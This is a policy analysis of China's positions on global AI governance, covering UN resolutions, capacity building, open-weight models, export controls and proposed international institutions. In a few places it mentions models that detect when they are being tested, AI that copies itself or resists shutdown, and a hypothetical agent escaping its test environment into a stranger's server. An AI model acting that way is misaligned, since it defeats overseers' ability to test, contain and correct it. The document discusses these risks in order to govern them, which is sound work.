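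Its priorities on biological weapons are studies that measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, shared filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. For cyberattacks, the contributors want harder tests, faster repair of vulnerable software and shared reporting of serious incidents. On loss of control, they ask for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and for "clear, operationalizable red lines". They also want hardware that would let a company or state prove it is keeping a commitment without exposing its secrets.

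The passages on open-weight models are the most surprising, given who took part. When CnAISDA launched, Fu Ying wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that open models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency helps people find problems. She also disputed Yoshua Bengio's warnings about them. Fifteen months later, a committee that included Bengio, Yao and Xue oversaw a text warning that developers were about to release open models with worrying biological abilities and no effective safeguards. The contributors recognise the benefits of open models and don't ask anyone to stop releasing them. They recommend testing these models for the worst misuse before release and filtering the training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove later. TC260 had recommended the same kind of filtering in 2024.

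Agreement was easier because the conferences left policy out. The documents list problems worth solving but don't require anyone to solve them, fund the work or share the results. They are good evidence that leading scientists in China and the West see the same technical gaps, but much weaker evidence that their governments would let them work together on those gaps.

### Can rivals safely share safety research?

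Proponents of sharing safety research make two arguments. An AI accident or attack can hurt people far from where it starts, so each country gains when its rivals' systems are safer. Safety knowledge also gives little competitive advantage, so a country loses little by sharing it. Both Singapore documents compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. Bucknall and colleagues offer a closer parallel from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

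The weak point is the claim about competitive advantage, because safety work often makes AI more capable as well. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they like. This makes the model both better behaved and more useful. Similarly, an AI agent that reliably does as it is told is safer, but it is also a better product and military tool. The 2026 Singapore document describes progress on reliable agents as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". Even people who favour cooperation take the problem seriously. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier* (Singer, 2024) urged Britain to work with China on frontier safety but to check that technical exchanges would not improve China's AI.

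The best reply is to choose subjects where the overlap is small. Bucknall and colleagues think that research on verification and on shared protocols, such as a common definition of an incident, carries less risk than joint testing or shared computing facilities. Protocols mostly consist of what both sides already know, and a method for proving how much computing power a company used does not make its model more capable. A rival might still hide a backdoor in a verification tool to cheat later, but the developers could publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar worry by letting countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

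This reply is convincing for vocabulary, incident definitions and much verification research, but not for joint tests of weapons-related abilities, where both the danger and the secrecy are greatest. Bucknall and colleagues compared only the risks of cooperation and left the benefits for later work, so the safest subjects on their list may not be the most valuable.

Open-weight models partly solve the problem. American and Chinese testers can each download the same model, test it in private and compare only their conclusions, which protects their methods. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open, so American testers can already test them without permission. Chinese testers can't do the same with the leading American models, because the developers don't release the weights.

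## The United Nations as the main channel, and equal access to AI

Chinese officials say that governments should make rules for AI at the United Nations, where 193 states have a seat, because small groups like the International Network of AI Safety Institutes leave out most of the world. The network's founding members included only one African country, Kenya, and none from Latin America. The officials add that a seat is of little use to a country without computers, data or trained people, so richer countries should share the technology too.

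### From "AI affects everyone" to "the UN should lead"

China's official case rests mainly on two texts. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) carries Xi's authority. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office (2024) published the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* at the World AI Conference in July 2024. The declaration is written as "we" but names no signatories, so it is weak evidence of what any government other than China's agreed to.

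The Initiative describes governing AI as "a common task faced by all countries in the world", and China concludes from this that every country should have a say. China wants all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and developing countries to have more representation.

The claim that countries affected by AI should have an equal say over it needs some support. Countries affected by a neighbour's factories can expect a hearing, but they don't normally get a vote on how those factories are run. The claim is more convincing for frontier risk, because no country can opt out of a pandemic or a runaway system that started with someone else's model.

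The claim that only the UN includes everyone is close to true as a statement about membership. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (2024) looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The G7 members had joined all seven initiatives, while 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 African states but none of the 29 in the Western group. China speaks for the excluded countries, but it had itself joined at least two of the seven initiatives, the Bletchley Declaration and the G20's AI principles.

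China therefore concludes that the UN should lead on AI governance. The Initiative mentions the UN only in its last paragraph, where it supports UN discussions about an international institution for AI. Nine months later, the Shanghai Declaration endorsed "the role of the United Nations as the main channel". In September 2024, Foreign Minister Wang (2024) went further in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, calling for a governance mechanism within the UN in which all countries take part.

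Universal membership alone doesn't make the UN the right main channel, since a body can include every country and still govern AI badly. Chinese advocates of a central UN role have offered two further reasons. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024), a scholar's account of the official view, that the UN can overcome the fragmentation of AI rules by bringing different national practices into one framework. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang praised the UN's record on nuclear and biological governance and said it should play a similarly central role in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

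Ding's precedents don't fit well with the argument for equal access to AI. The nuclear regime is the strongest example of UN-linked control over a dangerous technology because, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has inspections. But it also gives states unequal rights, since it rests on a treaty that allows five states, including China, to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the other parties.

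China also has an interest in moving the debate to the UN and away from the forums where it is weakest. It has a veto in the Security Council and many partners in the General Assembly, but it does not belong to the G7 or the OECD. Cai admits that China has long lagged in building international mechanisms and has no rule-making communities of its own comparable to NATO. The argument for the UN may still be sound, but this interest helps explain why China makes it so often.

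### What the two texts ask for

The Initiative's requests on safety are general. It calls on governments to set up testing based on levels of risk, on developers to keep AI under human control and make it traceable, and on everyone to work together to keep it from terrorists and organised criminals. It also calls on "major countries" to be especially careful with military AI.

The requests on access are more clearly aimed at the United States. China wants countries to share AI knowledge and release AI technologies as open source. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. Chinese diplomats commonly use the second phrase for American sanctions and export controls.

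The Shanghai Declaration repeats much of this and also proposes platforms for transferring technology, a fair distribution of AI infrastructure and joint work on datasets. On safety, it asks countries to share their methods for testing and certifying AI, and to act together against AI-assisted hacking and disinformation.

Neither text mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or AI that copies itself or resists shutdown. TC260 listed most of these dangers only two months after the Shanghai conference. The omission was probably deliberate, or at least convenient, because the texts were meant to attract developing countries, and promises of access do that better than warnings about catastrophe.

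### Unequal access as a failure of governance

In the second half of the case, the gap between rich and poor countries is a problem of governance as well as development. For example, a health ministry might buy a foreign AI system to read X-rays. Without trained staff, it cannot test whether the system works on its patients. Without computing power, it cannot adapt the system, and without local data, it cannot show the seller what went wrong. The country may have a vote on international standards for medical AI, but it has little of the knowledge it needs to use that vote well.

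The Initiative therefore calls for help closing the gap in "AI and its governance capacity". The UN calls such help capacity building, which means giving poorer countries the skills, computing power, data and models to use and govern AI. Ding was blunter at Davos, where he warned against AI becoming a "game for the rich".

Developing countries do have less access to AI. The UN advisory body reported that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, though it called this a rough indicator because many such clusters lack the chips that AI needs. The body must not have counted China as a developing country, since China has large clusters, though China still describes itself to poorer countries as a "fellow developing" country.

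The argument is strongest where help improves a country's ability to govern AI. Help with using AI is also valuable but can make a country more dependent on the supplier. A free model and a data centre supplied by China, or by the United States, might give a government good services while leaving it unable to judge or replace either.

### Two resolutions in four months

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions devoted to AI. The United States led the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. China led the second, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. Both passed without a vote, are non-binding, and exclude military AI.

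| | Led by the United States, 21 March | Led by China, 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsors | 123, including China | 143, including the United States |
| Testing and incidents | Test for risks before release, and let outsiders report flaws, misuse and incidents | No specific measure |
| Human rights | Stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | General respect for human rights |
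| Help for poorer countries | Funding, infrastructure, and technology transfer on mutually agreed terms | The same, plus joint laboratories, training centres and help with national AI strategies |

China was not among the 55 countries that first put forward the American text in March, but it joined later. The March and July resolutions overlap more than their titles suggest. The first paragraph of decisions in the March resolution is a promise to bridge the "artificial intelligence and other digital divides", and the July one opens with nearly the same words. When the American representative introduced the March text, she said countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Premier Li Qiang had made almost the same point at Davos two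 months earlier.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role", as Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. At the same press conference, held the day the July resolution passed, he criticized a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said the American measures did not foster the "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" that the resolution calls for, and warned that they would divide the world over AI standards and rules. The United States had co-sponsored the resolution and evidently didn't read this wording as a ban on investment controls.

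The July resolution supports UN leadership less strongly than Chinese officials suggest. It backs a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, which means aid and training. On governance, it calls only for developing countries to have a meaningful part in international forums. It does not use the phrase "main channel". Nearly 150 countries co-sponsored the Chinese text about sharing AI, which is a diplomatic success, but co-sponsoring it did not mean agreeing that the UN should make the rules.

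Both resolutions also contain little about frontier risk. The March text refers to accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors", and the July text to "potential risks and challenges". One complaint came from the South Centre, a policy institute that belongs to developing countries. In *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, Munoz Tellez (2024) wrote that the March text did not recognise the risks sufficiently, and contrasted narrow AI tools with future systems that might be able to take control. This suggests that poorer countries' concerns extend beyond access.

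### The Action Plan and the Group of Friends

In September 2024 China and Zambia hosted a meeting at the UN on capacity building, where Wang announced the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024). The plan has five goals: infrastructure, AI in industry, education and training, data, and safety. It then lists ten actions that China offers to take, such as building joint laboratories, developing models with other countries, and helping create datasets in languages that AI companies neglect.

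Most of the ten actions begin with "China is ready to". Only one has a number and a deadline, a promise to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. The first workshop had already taken place in Shanghai with participants from nearly 40 countries. The plan does not mention a sum of money or amount of computing power.

One goal and one of the plan's ten actions concern safety. The goal is ambitious because it includes joint risk assessment of AI research and a UN framework of compatible standards. The action is to exchange policies and share methods for testing, evaluation, certification and regulation. If China did this well, a regulator in Lusaka could learn to test a model before approving it for hospitals. That would serve governance better than most of the other actions, but the plan gives no details of how the sharing would work.

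China also proposed a "group of friends", the UN term for an informal group of states that support a cause. China and Zambia chaired the first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building in New York on 3 December 2024. Representatives of more than 80 other countries attended, including the United States, Britain, France and Russia, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. Attendance doesn't commit a country to the group's aims, and a month later Concordia AI found few public details of the group's plans. More than 70 countries sent representatives to a second event in May 2025, according to *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (China Association for Science and Technology, 2025).

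China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a later Chinese plan, from July 2026, that calls for more support for AI capacity building in developing countries. At the same time, the state planning commission published its third collection of case studies, covering ten examples of Chinese cooperation abroad. The donor chose these cases, which show that projects exist but cannot show whether the recipients are now better able to govern AI.

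### The UN's own proposals

The UN had been developing its own proposals through its High-level Advisory Body on AI, which had 39 members from 33 countries, including Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan. Members served in a personal capacity, and the body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, records a majority consensus that no member had to accept in full. Zeng and Zhang's membership shows that Chinese experts helped shape the report's ideas, but not that Beijing approved of them.

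The advisory body published its final report in September 2024 with seven recommendations:

- a scientific panel to report each year on AI's abilities, opportunities and risks
- a policy dialogue among governments and others, twice a year
- an exchange to compare and debate AI standards
- a network of training centres with shared computing power and data
- a global fund for AI
- a framework for managing training data
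- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to connect the rest.

The body's aims on access were more modest than China's. Its fund would "put a floor under the AI divide", but the body said it could not promise computing power that even the wealthiest countries struggle to get. A fairly small fund might pay for shared safety-testing tools and for shared computers on which developers could train small or medium-sized models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language. Such a floor is much more achievable than equality, and it would solve a good part of the health ministry's problem.

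The advisory body decided against recommending a new agency with powers to monitor and enforce. The case for one "has not been made thus far", it wrote, and governments were reluctant to create an expensive organisation. It thought they might need to reconsider if, for example, uncontrollable AI systems became a real prospect, but warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late. To address this tension, it proposed using the scientific panel and the dialogue to watch for emerging threats.

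Member states took up part of this in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that they adopted on 22 September 2024. They decided to create the panel and the dialogue (ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces the clauses), but on the fund they asked the Secretary-General only for options for voluntary financing. He has since submitted them, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*.

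Agreeing on the terms for the two new bodies took another eleven months. Civil society groups grew more uneasy with successive drafts, and Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported serious concerns about whether the result would be transparent, effective and based on human rights. The General Assembly adopted the terms on 26 August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The panel has 40 members. The United Nations' July draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited both bodies to non-military AI, which excludes a state's own cyber weapons from their work.

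The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Onmanorama (2026), and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session the same month. The dialogue cannot set rules. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes it as a discussion forum whose co-chairs write summaries that feed into other UN processes.

On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Governments needed almost that long to agree on the terms of two bodies with no power over anyone. To create a framework with real oversight by November 2027, they would have to move much faster, and the United States and China would probably have to reach an agreement first.

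### Objections to a UN-led system

The most obvious objection to using the UN as the main channel is that a few states hold the frontier systems. If the American and Chinese governments don't restrain their developers, a General Assembly resolution will make no practical difference, even if most of the other 191 countries vote for it. On this view, the states with the most capable models should agree on limits among themselves.

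There is a good reply, though it supports a smaller role for the UN than China claims. Frontier abilities spread, and the advisory body wrote that as they do, the "illusion" that any one group of states could control the technology will diminish. A rule agreed by two countries would then need nearly every other country to comply, and those that had no part in writing it would have less reason to do so. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty shows how an agreement between great powers can fit together with a UN process. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the treaty between them, other states won changes in the negotiations, and the General Assembly endorsed the result in 1968. The UN's role was useful but not the leading one, since it made a bargain between great powers more legitimate.

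The UN is also slow. The Secretary-General's office first proposed the advisory body in 2020 and formed it in October 2023. The panel's preliminary report came 21 months after the Compact. By contrast, within about a year of their creation, the first AI safety institutes had tested a leading American model before its release.

Defenders of the UN process can point out that the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI within four months when the United States and China both wanted them. Delay at the UN comes mostly from disagreement among governments, and a smaller forum that included both countries would have the same disagreement. This argument is fair for rules but much less persuasive for testing models and warning about incidents, because a few capable institutes can do that work without waiting for 193 governments. China's case for the UN does not require giving up such arrangements,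 although its attacks on "exclusive groups" make them harder to defend politically.

The most serious objection is that a government could use the proposals' language on sovereignty to refuse outside questions about censorship or surveillance, or a foreign test of its most dangerous model. The Initiative asks companies to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and asks governments to cooperate with "full respect for differences in policies and practices". The Shanghai Declaration encourages each country to write its own AI rules according to its "national conditions". Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* says China uses words such as "fairness" and "multilateralism" to promote state-centred rules as an alternative to norms based on individual rights. *From innovation to deployment*, an article on China's later action plan for AI governance,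 similarly finds its promises of inclusion state-centric and short on operational substance.

Many governments have honest reasons to want this protection. A small country may fear that foreign chatbots will influence its elections, and it has few other defences. The American-led resolution uses similar language to China's, deferring to "national priorities and circumstances". States also exercise their sovereignty when they accept inspections. *Governing AI for Humanity* notes that 182 of them have signed comprehensive nuclear safeguards agreements.

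The reply shows that sovereignty and scrutiny can coexist, but not that China would accept scrutiny in this case. The Initiative supports AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but it doesn't say whether foreigners may review it. That is the question that matters for frontier risk, and China could remove much of the suspicion by offering foreign reviewers access to even one of its leading models during development, before its weights are public.

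### An open model that could help make a pathogen

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model that is excellent at biology. It could help laboratories in poorer countries to develop vaccines, but tests show that it would also help an unskilled person to make a dangerous pathogen. The company must decide how to share it:

| Way of sharing | What a laboratory in a poorer country gains | What happens to the danger |
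|---|---|---|
| Publish the full weights | It can run and adapt the model without anyone's permission | Anyone else can too, and nobody can recall the model |
| Publish a version trained without weapons-related material | The same independence, but weaker help with some legitimate biology | It falls, though a skilled attacker might restore some of the missing knowledge |
| Offer access through the company's own servers | The full model, as long as the company allows it | The company can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker |

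China's principles support both open release of AI and limits on who can use it. The Initiative calls for making AI available under open-source terms and for keeping it from terrorists. The July resolution notes both the benefits and the "potential risks" of open models and encourages governments to weigh them, and the Action Plan promises to build open-source communities "in a responsible manner". None of these texts specifies how to balance openness against risk, or how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private.

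Equal access does not require full publication, because a rule that denies everyone the ability to make pathogens treats all countries equally. Poorer countries would have more to lose from a release that went wrong, since they have fewer hospitals and would probably wait longer for vaccines. If every affected state should have a say, one company should not be able to expose all of them to a new pandemic risk by putting a file online. China's own first premise is therefore a strong argument against unrestricted release in this case, though neither the Initiative nor the Declaration includes that conclusion.

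The second option is usually the best because it preserves most of the independence that makes open models valuable. TC260 and the scientists at Singapore have both recommended the filtering it needs. For work that requires the full model, supervised access for vetted laboratories would be safer, but governments such as Kenya's or Indonesia's would reasonably ask what happens if the company or its home government withdraws that access. A guarantee of continued access, overseen by someone other than the supplier, would partly address that worry. The UN's proposed network of training centres might be a suitable host for this arrangement.

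### Export controls on both sides

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, arguing that they could strengthen the Chinese military. China sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the UN in September 2024 that AI must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony". The controls also limit what China can offer other countries, because its difficulty buying enough chips for itself leaves fewer for data centres abroad.

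On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and licensing would be simpler for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

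China can fairly claim some consistency. The exemptions protect the kind of access that most people in poorer countries would use, and the July resolution mentioned technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms". A state may also, without contradiction, oppose controls that target one country while accepting controls on a dangerous product.

The details of the controls don't fit their stated aims well, which weakens that defence. A control designed mainly to prevent misuse would be strictest about new open-weight releases, because nobody can take them back, yet these get the simpler procedure. Controls on computing-cluster technology have more to do with keeping a commercial or strategic lead. And a government that wanted to run a restricted Chinese model in its own data centre, where no foreign company could switch it off, would need Beijing's permission, although the Action Plan had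 promised to help such governments "truly access AI".

China and the United States now each justify their own controls on security grounds and treat the other's as an obstacle to development. China's position would be more credible if it applied the same test to both countries' controls. For example, a government might have to name the harm a control prevents, restrict no more than is needed to prevent it, and give other countries a way to appeal. American chip controls and the Chinese draft might both fail such a test in places. How the commerce ministry handles its first applications from developing countries will show what China means by equal access better than another resolution would.

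## International institutions proposed by Chinese experts

China's government wanted the UN to lead on AI, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for a UN institution in March 2024, but Concordia AI's summary of his remarks mentions no tasks, members or powers. A few Chinese experts were more specific. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences made the strongest proposals, first alone and later with a large international group, while a team from Tsinghua University and Alibaba proposed something much weaker. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed the Venice statement, which backed an international body to connect national safety authorities.

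### Three designs

If a company were about to release a model that could help people make a pathogen, a central organisation with its own rules and inspectors could demand to test the model and press the company's government to delay the release. The usual example of such an organisation is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

Overlapping bodies would divide the work, an arrangement political scientists call a regime complex. For example, the World Health Organization might assess the danger to health, a standards organisation might write the test, and a coordinating office might look for anything they had missed. In March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI governance would probably take this form, with "multiple institutions within and across several functional areas".

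An advisory scientific panel would publish what researchers know about frontier AI models and leave decisions to governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for global warming.

A central organisation makes it clear who is responsible, but governments would have to give it authority over some of their most valuable companies. Overlapping bodies can start with their existing staff and rules, but governments can then choose whichever body suits them. A panel is the easiest to agree on, largely because it has no enforcement power.

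### Zeng Yi's UN agency

Zeng made two proposals within eight days in July 2023. On 18 July he suggested that the UN Security Council consider a working group of experts on AI, peace and security. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs, published the text of his briefing as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). The working group would study short-term and long-term dangers and help Council members make decisions, but would have no powers of its own. Zeng thought experts would agree more easily than diplomats, which is plausible for the science but less so for questions like who may build which AI systems.

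Zeng made a second, larger proposal in *Weaving a global network of AI governance* (2023), an article for the state newspaper Global Times. He called for a new UN agency at the centre of a network. UNESCO had written ethical principles, two other bodies worked on technical standards, and the OECD coordinated mostly rich countries, but nobody connected these efforts. Zeng also expected new AI working groups in the G20, in BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) and elsewhere.

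The agency would coordinate these bodies from above without commanding them. Zeng described the bodies as "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical", and they would also coordinate among themselves. Everyone would revise the rules periodically as countries learned what worked. The agency would cover issues from AI that exploits hatred and distrust to existential risk from superintelligence. Zeng wanted it to be as inclusive as possible and to guide the "AI major powers".

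That last task is the hard one, because a coordinator can persuade UNESCO and a standards body to stop duplicating work but has no obvious means of persuading Washington or Beijing to hold back a model. Zeng quoted the UN Secretary-General's suggestion that the agency draw on the IAEA, which carries out inspections, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards, and the IPCC, which summarises research. Because these bodies do such different things, the suggestion leaves open how much power the agency should have.

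A year later Zeng seemed to want something firmer. At a forum in Shanghai in July 2024, he called for a centralised UN office similar to the EU's AI Office, according to Concordia AI (2024). The EU office enforces a binding law and can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The UN has no such law, and Concordia AI's summary does not record which of these powers Zeng had in mind.

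By September, Zeng's wording was closer to the government's. In *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024), a speech to a World Internet Conference seminar, he asked for a global framework "with the United Nations as the main channel". He criticised "small yard and high fence", the American slogan for strict controls on a short list of technologies. But he also told this official audience that countries should plan together for catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI. He argued that the leading countries had the most immediate reason to cooperate because they were already having the most AI incidents.

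### Tsinghua and Alibaba's scientific panel

In mid-2024 Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba circulated *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and the Chinese approach"), a draft for comment. It recommended turning the UN's advisory body on AI into a permanent committee like the IPCC, with working groups that would meet regularly, do research and publish reports. The committee would advise governments but could not bind them.

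The team also wanted channels for countries to warn one another about AI risks and coordinate in an emergency, and a "single window" in each country for foreign counterparts to contact. The single window would be a modest but useful step, because several Chinese ministries share responsibility for AI and a foreign official with an urgent warning would otherwise have to guess which one to call.

The team argued for a weak body on the grounds that people still had only a preliminary understanding of how frontier AI works and what could go wrong. Early rules, they wrote, might hold back an industry to guard against imagined dangers. They thought even the scientists' red lines needed more research before anyone could define or enforce them. The draft concludes that the greatest risk is a lack of development.

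Two of the four authors worked for Alibaba, which sells large models and had an interest in slow regulation. The point about ignorance is still fair, but it supports caution in releasing models as much as in regulating them. A panel may also be too slow. The IPCC takes years to complete each full assessment, while a model can go from the laboratory to millions of users in months.

This is nevertheless the only one of the three designs that the UN has clearly adopted, through the scientific panel it set up in 2025. The panel's members include experts in machine learning, public health and human rights, according to Fudan University.

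### The World Internet Conference report

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* gives the fullest account of Zeng's ideas. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the work and released the report in November 2025. Contributors included Zhang Linghan, two CAICT researchers, several Western academics, and staff of Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax.

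The group proposes a global AI platform inside the UN, with a mandate from the General Assembly. The platform would build on the UN's existing office for digital technologies and coordinate UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and others. It would also set standards and have the "necessary implementation and oversight authority". Member states would gradually take on obligations by joining international conventions, so the platform would start as a coordinated network and could grow into something close to a central organisation.

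A dangerous model would pass through the system roughly as follows:

1. Companies and research institutions assess their models by a common standard and share the results. Countries also test frontier models jointly.
2. The UN's scientific panel helps to identify and classify the risk.
3. Experts discuss a routine risk among themselves, while a severe one goes to senior officials or heads of government.
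4. In an emergency, countries together suspend the research, stop the model's deployment or freeze the money behind it.

All countries would take part, but with different duties. The leading developers would be responsible for assessing frontier models, and those affected by the models would have a right to supervise. The platform would publish evaluations of how well each country kept its commitments, so that breaking them would damage that country's reputation. Governments, companies and members of the public could take disputes to mediation or arbitration.

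The report gives the least detail on the emergency step, which matters most for frontier risk. It sets no threshold for an emergency and no voting rule for declaring one. A General Assembly mandate would not help much, because the Assembly generally can't bind states. A convention would bind only the states that join it. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China could each veto them.

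A halt would also depend on national law. The Chinese legal scholar Zhou Hui argued in a 2025 essay, summarised in AI Safety in China, that the State Council should have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses existential risks. A government without this authority could agree to an international halt and then struggle to impose it on its own companies.

### What the group borrows from other treaties

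The World Internet Conference report ends with a long table that matches problems in AI governance to solutions from other fields. These are the closest to frontier risk, along with a standards model that the group uses mainly for content:

| What the group wants for AI | Model | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A common way to classify risks | The nuclear event scale | AI has no equivalent of a radiation dose |
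| A way to trace AI-generated content across borders | ISO/IEC technical standards | A forger can simply leave out the label |
| Agreement on preventing loss of control | The biological and chemical weapons conventions | Only the chemical convention has inspectors |
| Early reports of dangerous abilities | The treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents | The treaty binds states, but companies hold most of the facts about AI |
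| A quick joint response to emergencies | The WHO's emergency committees | Countries may ignore the resulting recommendations |

ISO and the IEC, which write voluntary international standards, are probably the easiest institutions to copy. If countries agreed on one format for marking AI-generated video, a platform in Brazil could recognise a label applied in China. Countries could also agree on a common test for biological misuse, which would do more to address frontier risk than the content labels in the report.

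The group cites the chemical and biological weapons conventions together for their cooperation and transparency, but only the chemical convention has a permanent organisation that inspects declared sites. Xiao Xi of Jilin University, whose essay is summarised in the same issue of AI Safety in China, counts the biological convention's lack of such a body among the weaknesses of existing rules on AI and biology. The chemical convention is therefore the better model for AI, although AI would be harder to inspect, because chemical inspectors can look for particular substances and production equipment, whereas a copied model fits on a few hard drives. China has already co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the chemical convention's organisation.

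### What an AI severity scale would need

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced it in 1990, after the Chernobyl disaster. The World Internet Conference group mentions it only in the table and doesn't develop an AI version. A comparable AI scale would need an agreed measure of harm, a duty to report and someone to classify each event.

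Nuclear engineers can measure the harm from an accident by how much radioactive material escaped and how large a dose people received. They can also rate an event that hurt nobody by how many of the plant's safety layers failed.

Some AI harms would be countable too. If attackers used an AI system to cut off a city's electricity, officials could add up the deaths, losses and hours without power. They would then have to agree how much of this harm to attribute to the AI, since the attackers might have succeeded without it.

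Near misses are much harder. Engineers know which barriers stood between a reactor fault and a meltdown, but if an AI agent escaped its test environment, entered a stranger's server and stopped there, nobody could say with confidence what had stood between it and a catastrophe. An open-weight model that turns out to help with pathogens is also difficult, because the harm might come years later or never.

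Existing incident counts don't measure severity. The group's own chart, drawn from OECD data, shows AI incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but sorts them only by type. Some of that rise may come from heavier press coverage. TC260's five-level scale grades how risky a system is, not how bad an event was.

Use of the nuclear scale is voluntary, but a separate treaty, opened for signature five months after Chernobyl, obliges its parties to warn other states about an accident whose radiation could cross borders. EU law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but no treaty obliges one government to warn another about an AI incident.

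Such a duty would also be harder to enforce than the nuclear one. Alarms at a Swedish power plant revealed the Chernobyl accident before the Soviet Union admitted to it, but neighbouring countries would have no similar way to detect an AI incident inside a company's data centre. They would depend on honest companies, or on employees willing to speak up. According to Concordia AI, Robert Trager of Oxford University argued at the Shanghai forum in 2024 that an international reporting regime could give countries an incentive to adopt common safety standards.

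Somebody has to classify each event. The country where a nuclear event happens rates it using a manual from the IAEA, which also circulates the result. This works reasonably well but leaves room for embarrassment and delay. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at 5 after a week and raised the rating to 7 only a month after the accident began. AI has no international manual of this standing, and many countries have no agency that could apply one.

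Governments could create the duty and the classifiers by agreement at any time. The measure is harder to create, at least for near misses, because it needs science that does not exist yet. A sensible first version would score only harm that has already happened and require countries to report near misses in plain words. This would be less simple than the nuclear scale, but a made-up number for a near miss could do more harm than no number.

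### Where the experts differ from their government

The experts agree with Beijing that AI governance should centre on the UN. The World Internet Conference group mentions WAICO among China's initiatives but builds its own design around the UN. It stresses equal access for developing countries and insists on respect for sovereignty. It also condemns export controls and "small cliques" without naming the United States, and presents China's rules on labelling AI-generated content as an example for others.

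Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group would give international institutions more power over countries, including China, than the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative does. The group calls for international monitoring of frontier models, public evaluations of each country's record, binding obligations and emergency halts. These measures would apply to Chinese laboratories as much as American ones. The government's initiative does not mention halting research across borders. The group also recommends learning from the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, a European-led treaty that China has never joined.

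The group is also more cautious about openness than the Initiative, which encourages open-source AI and addresses the risk of misuse with more general promises. To reduce misuse at its source, the group wants international rules for sensitive resources, including computing power and open-source algorithms.

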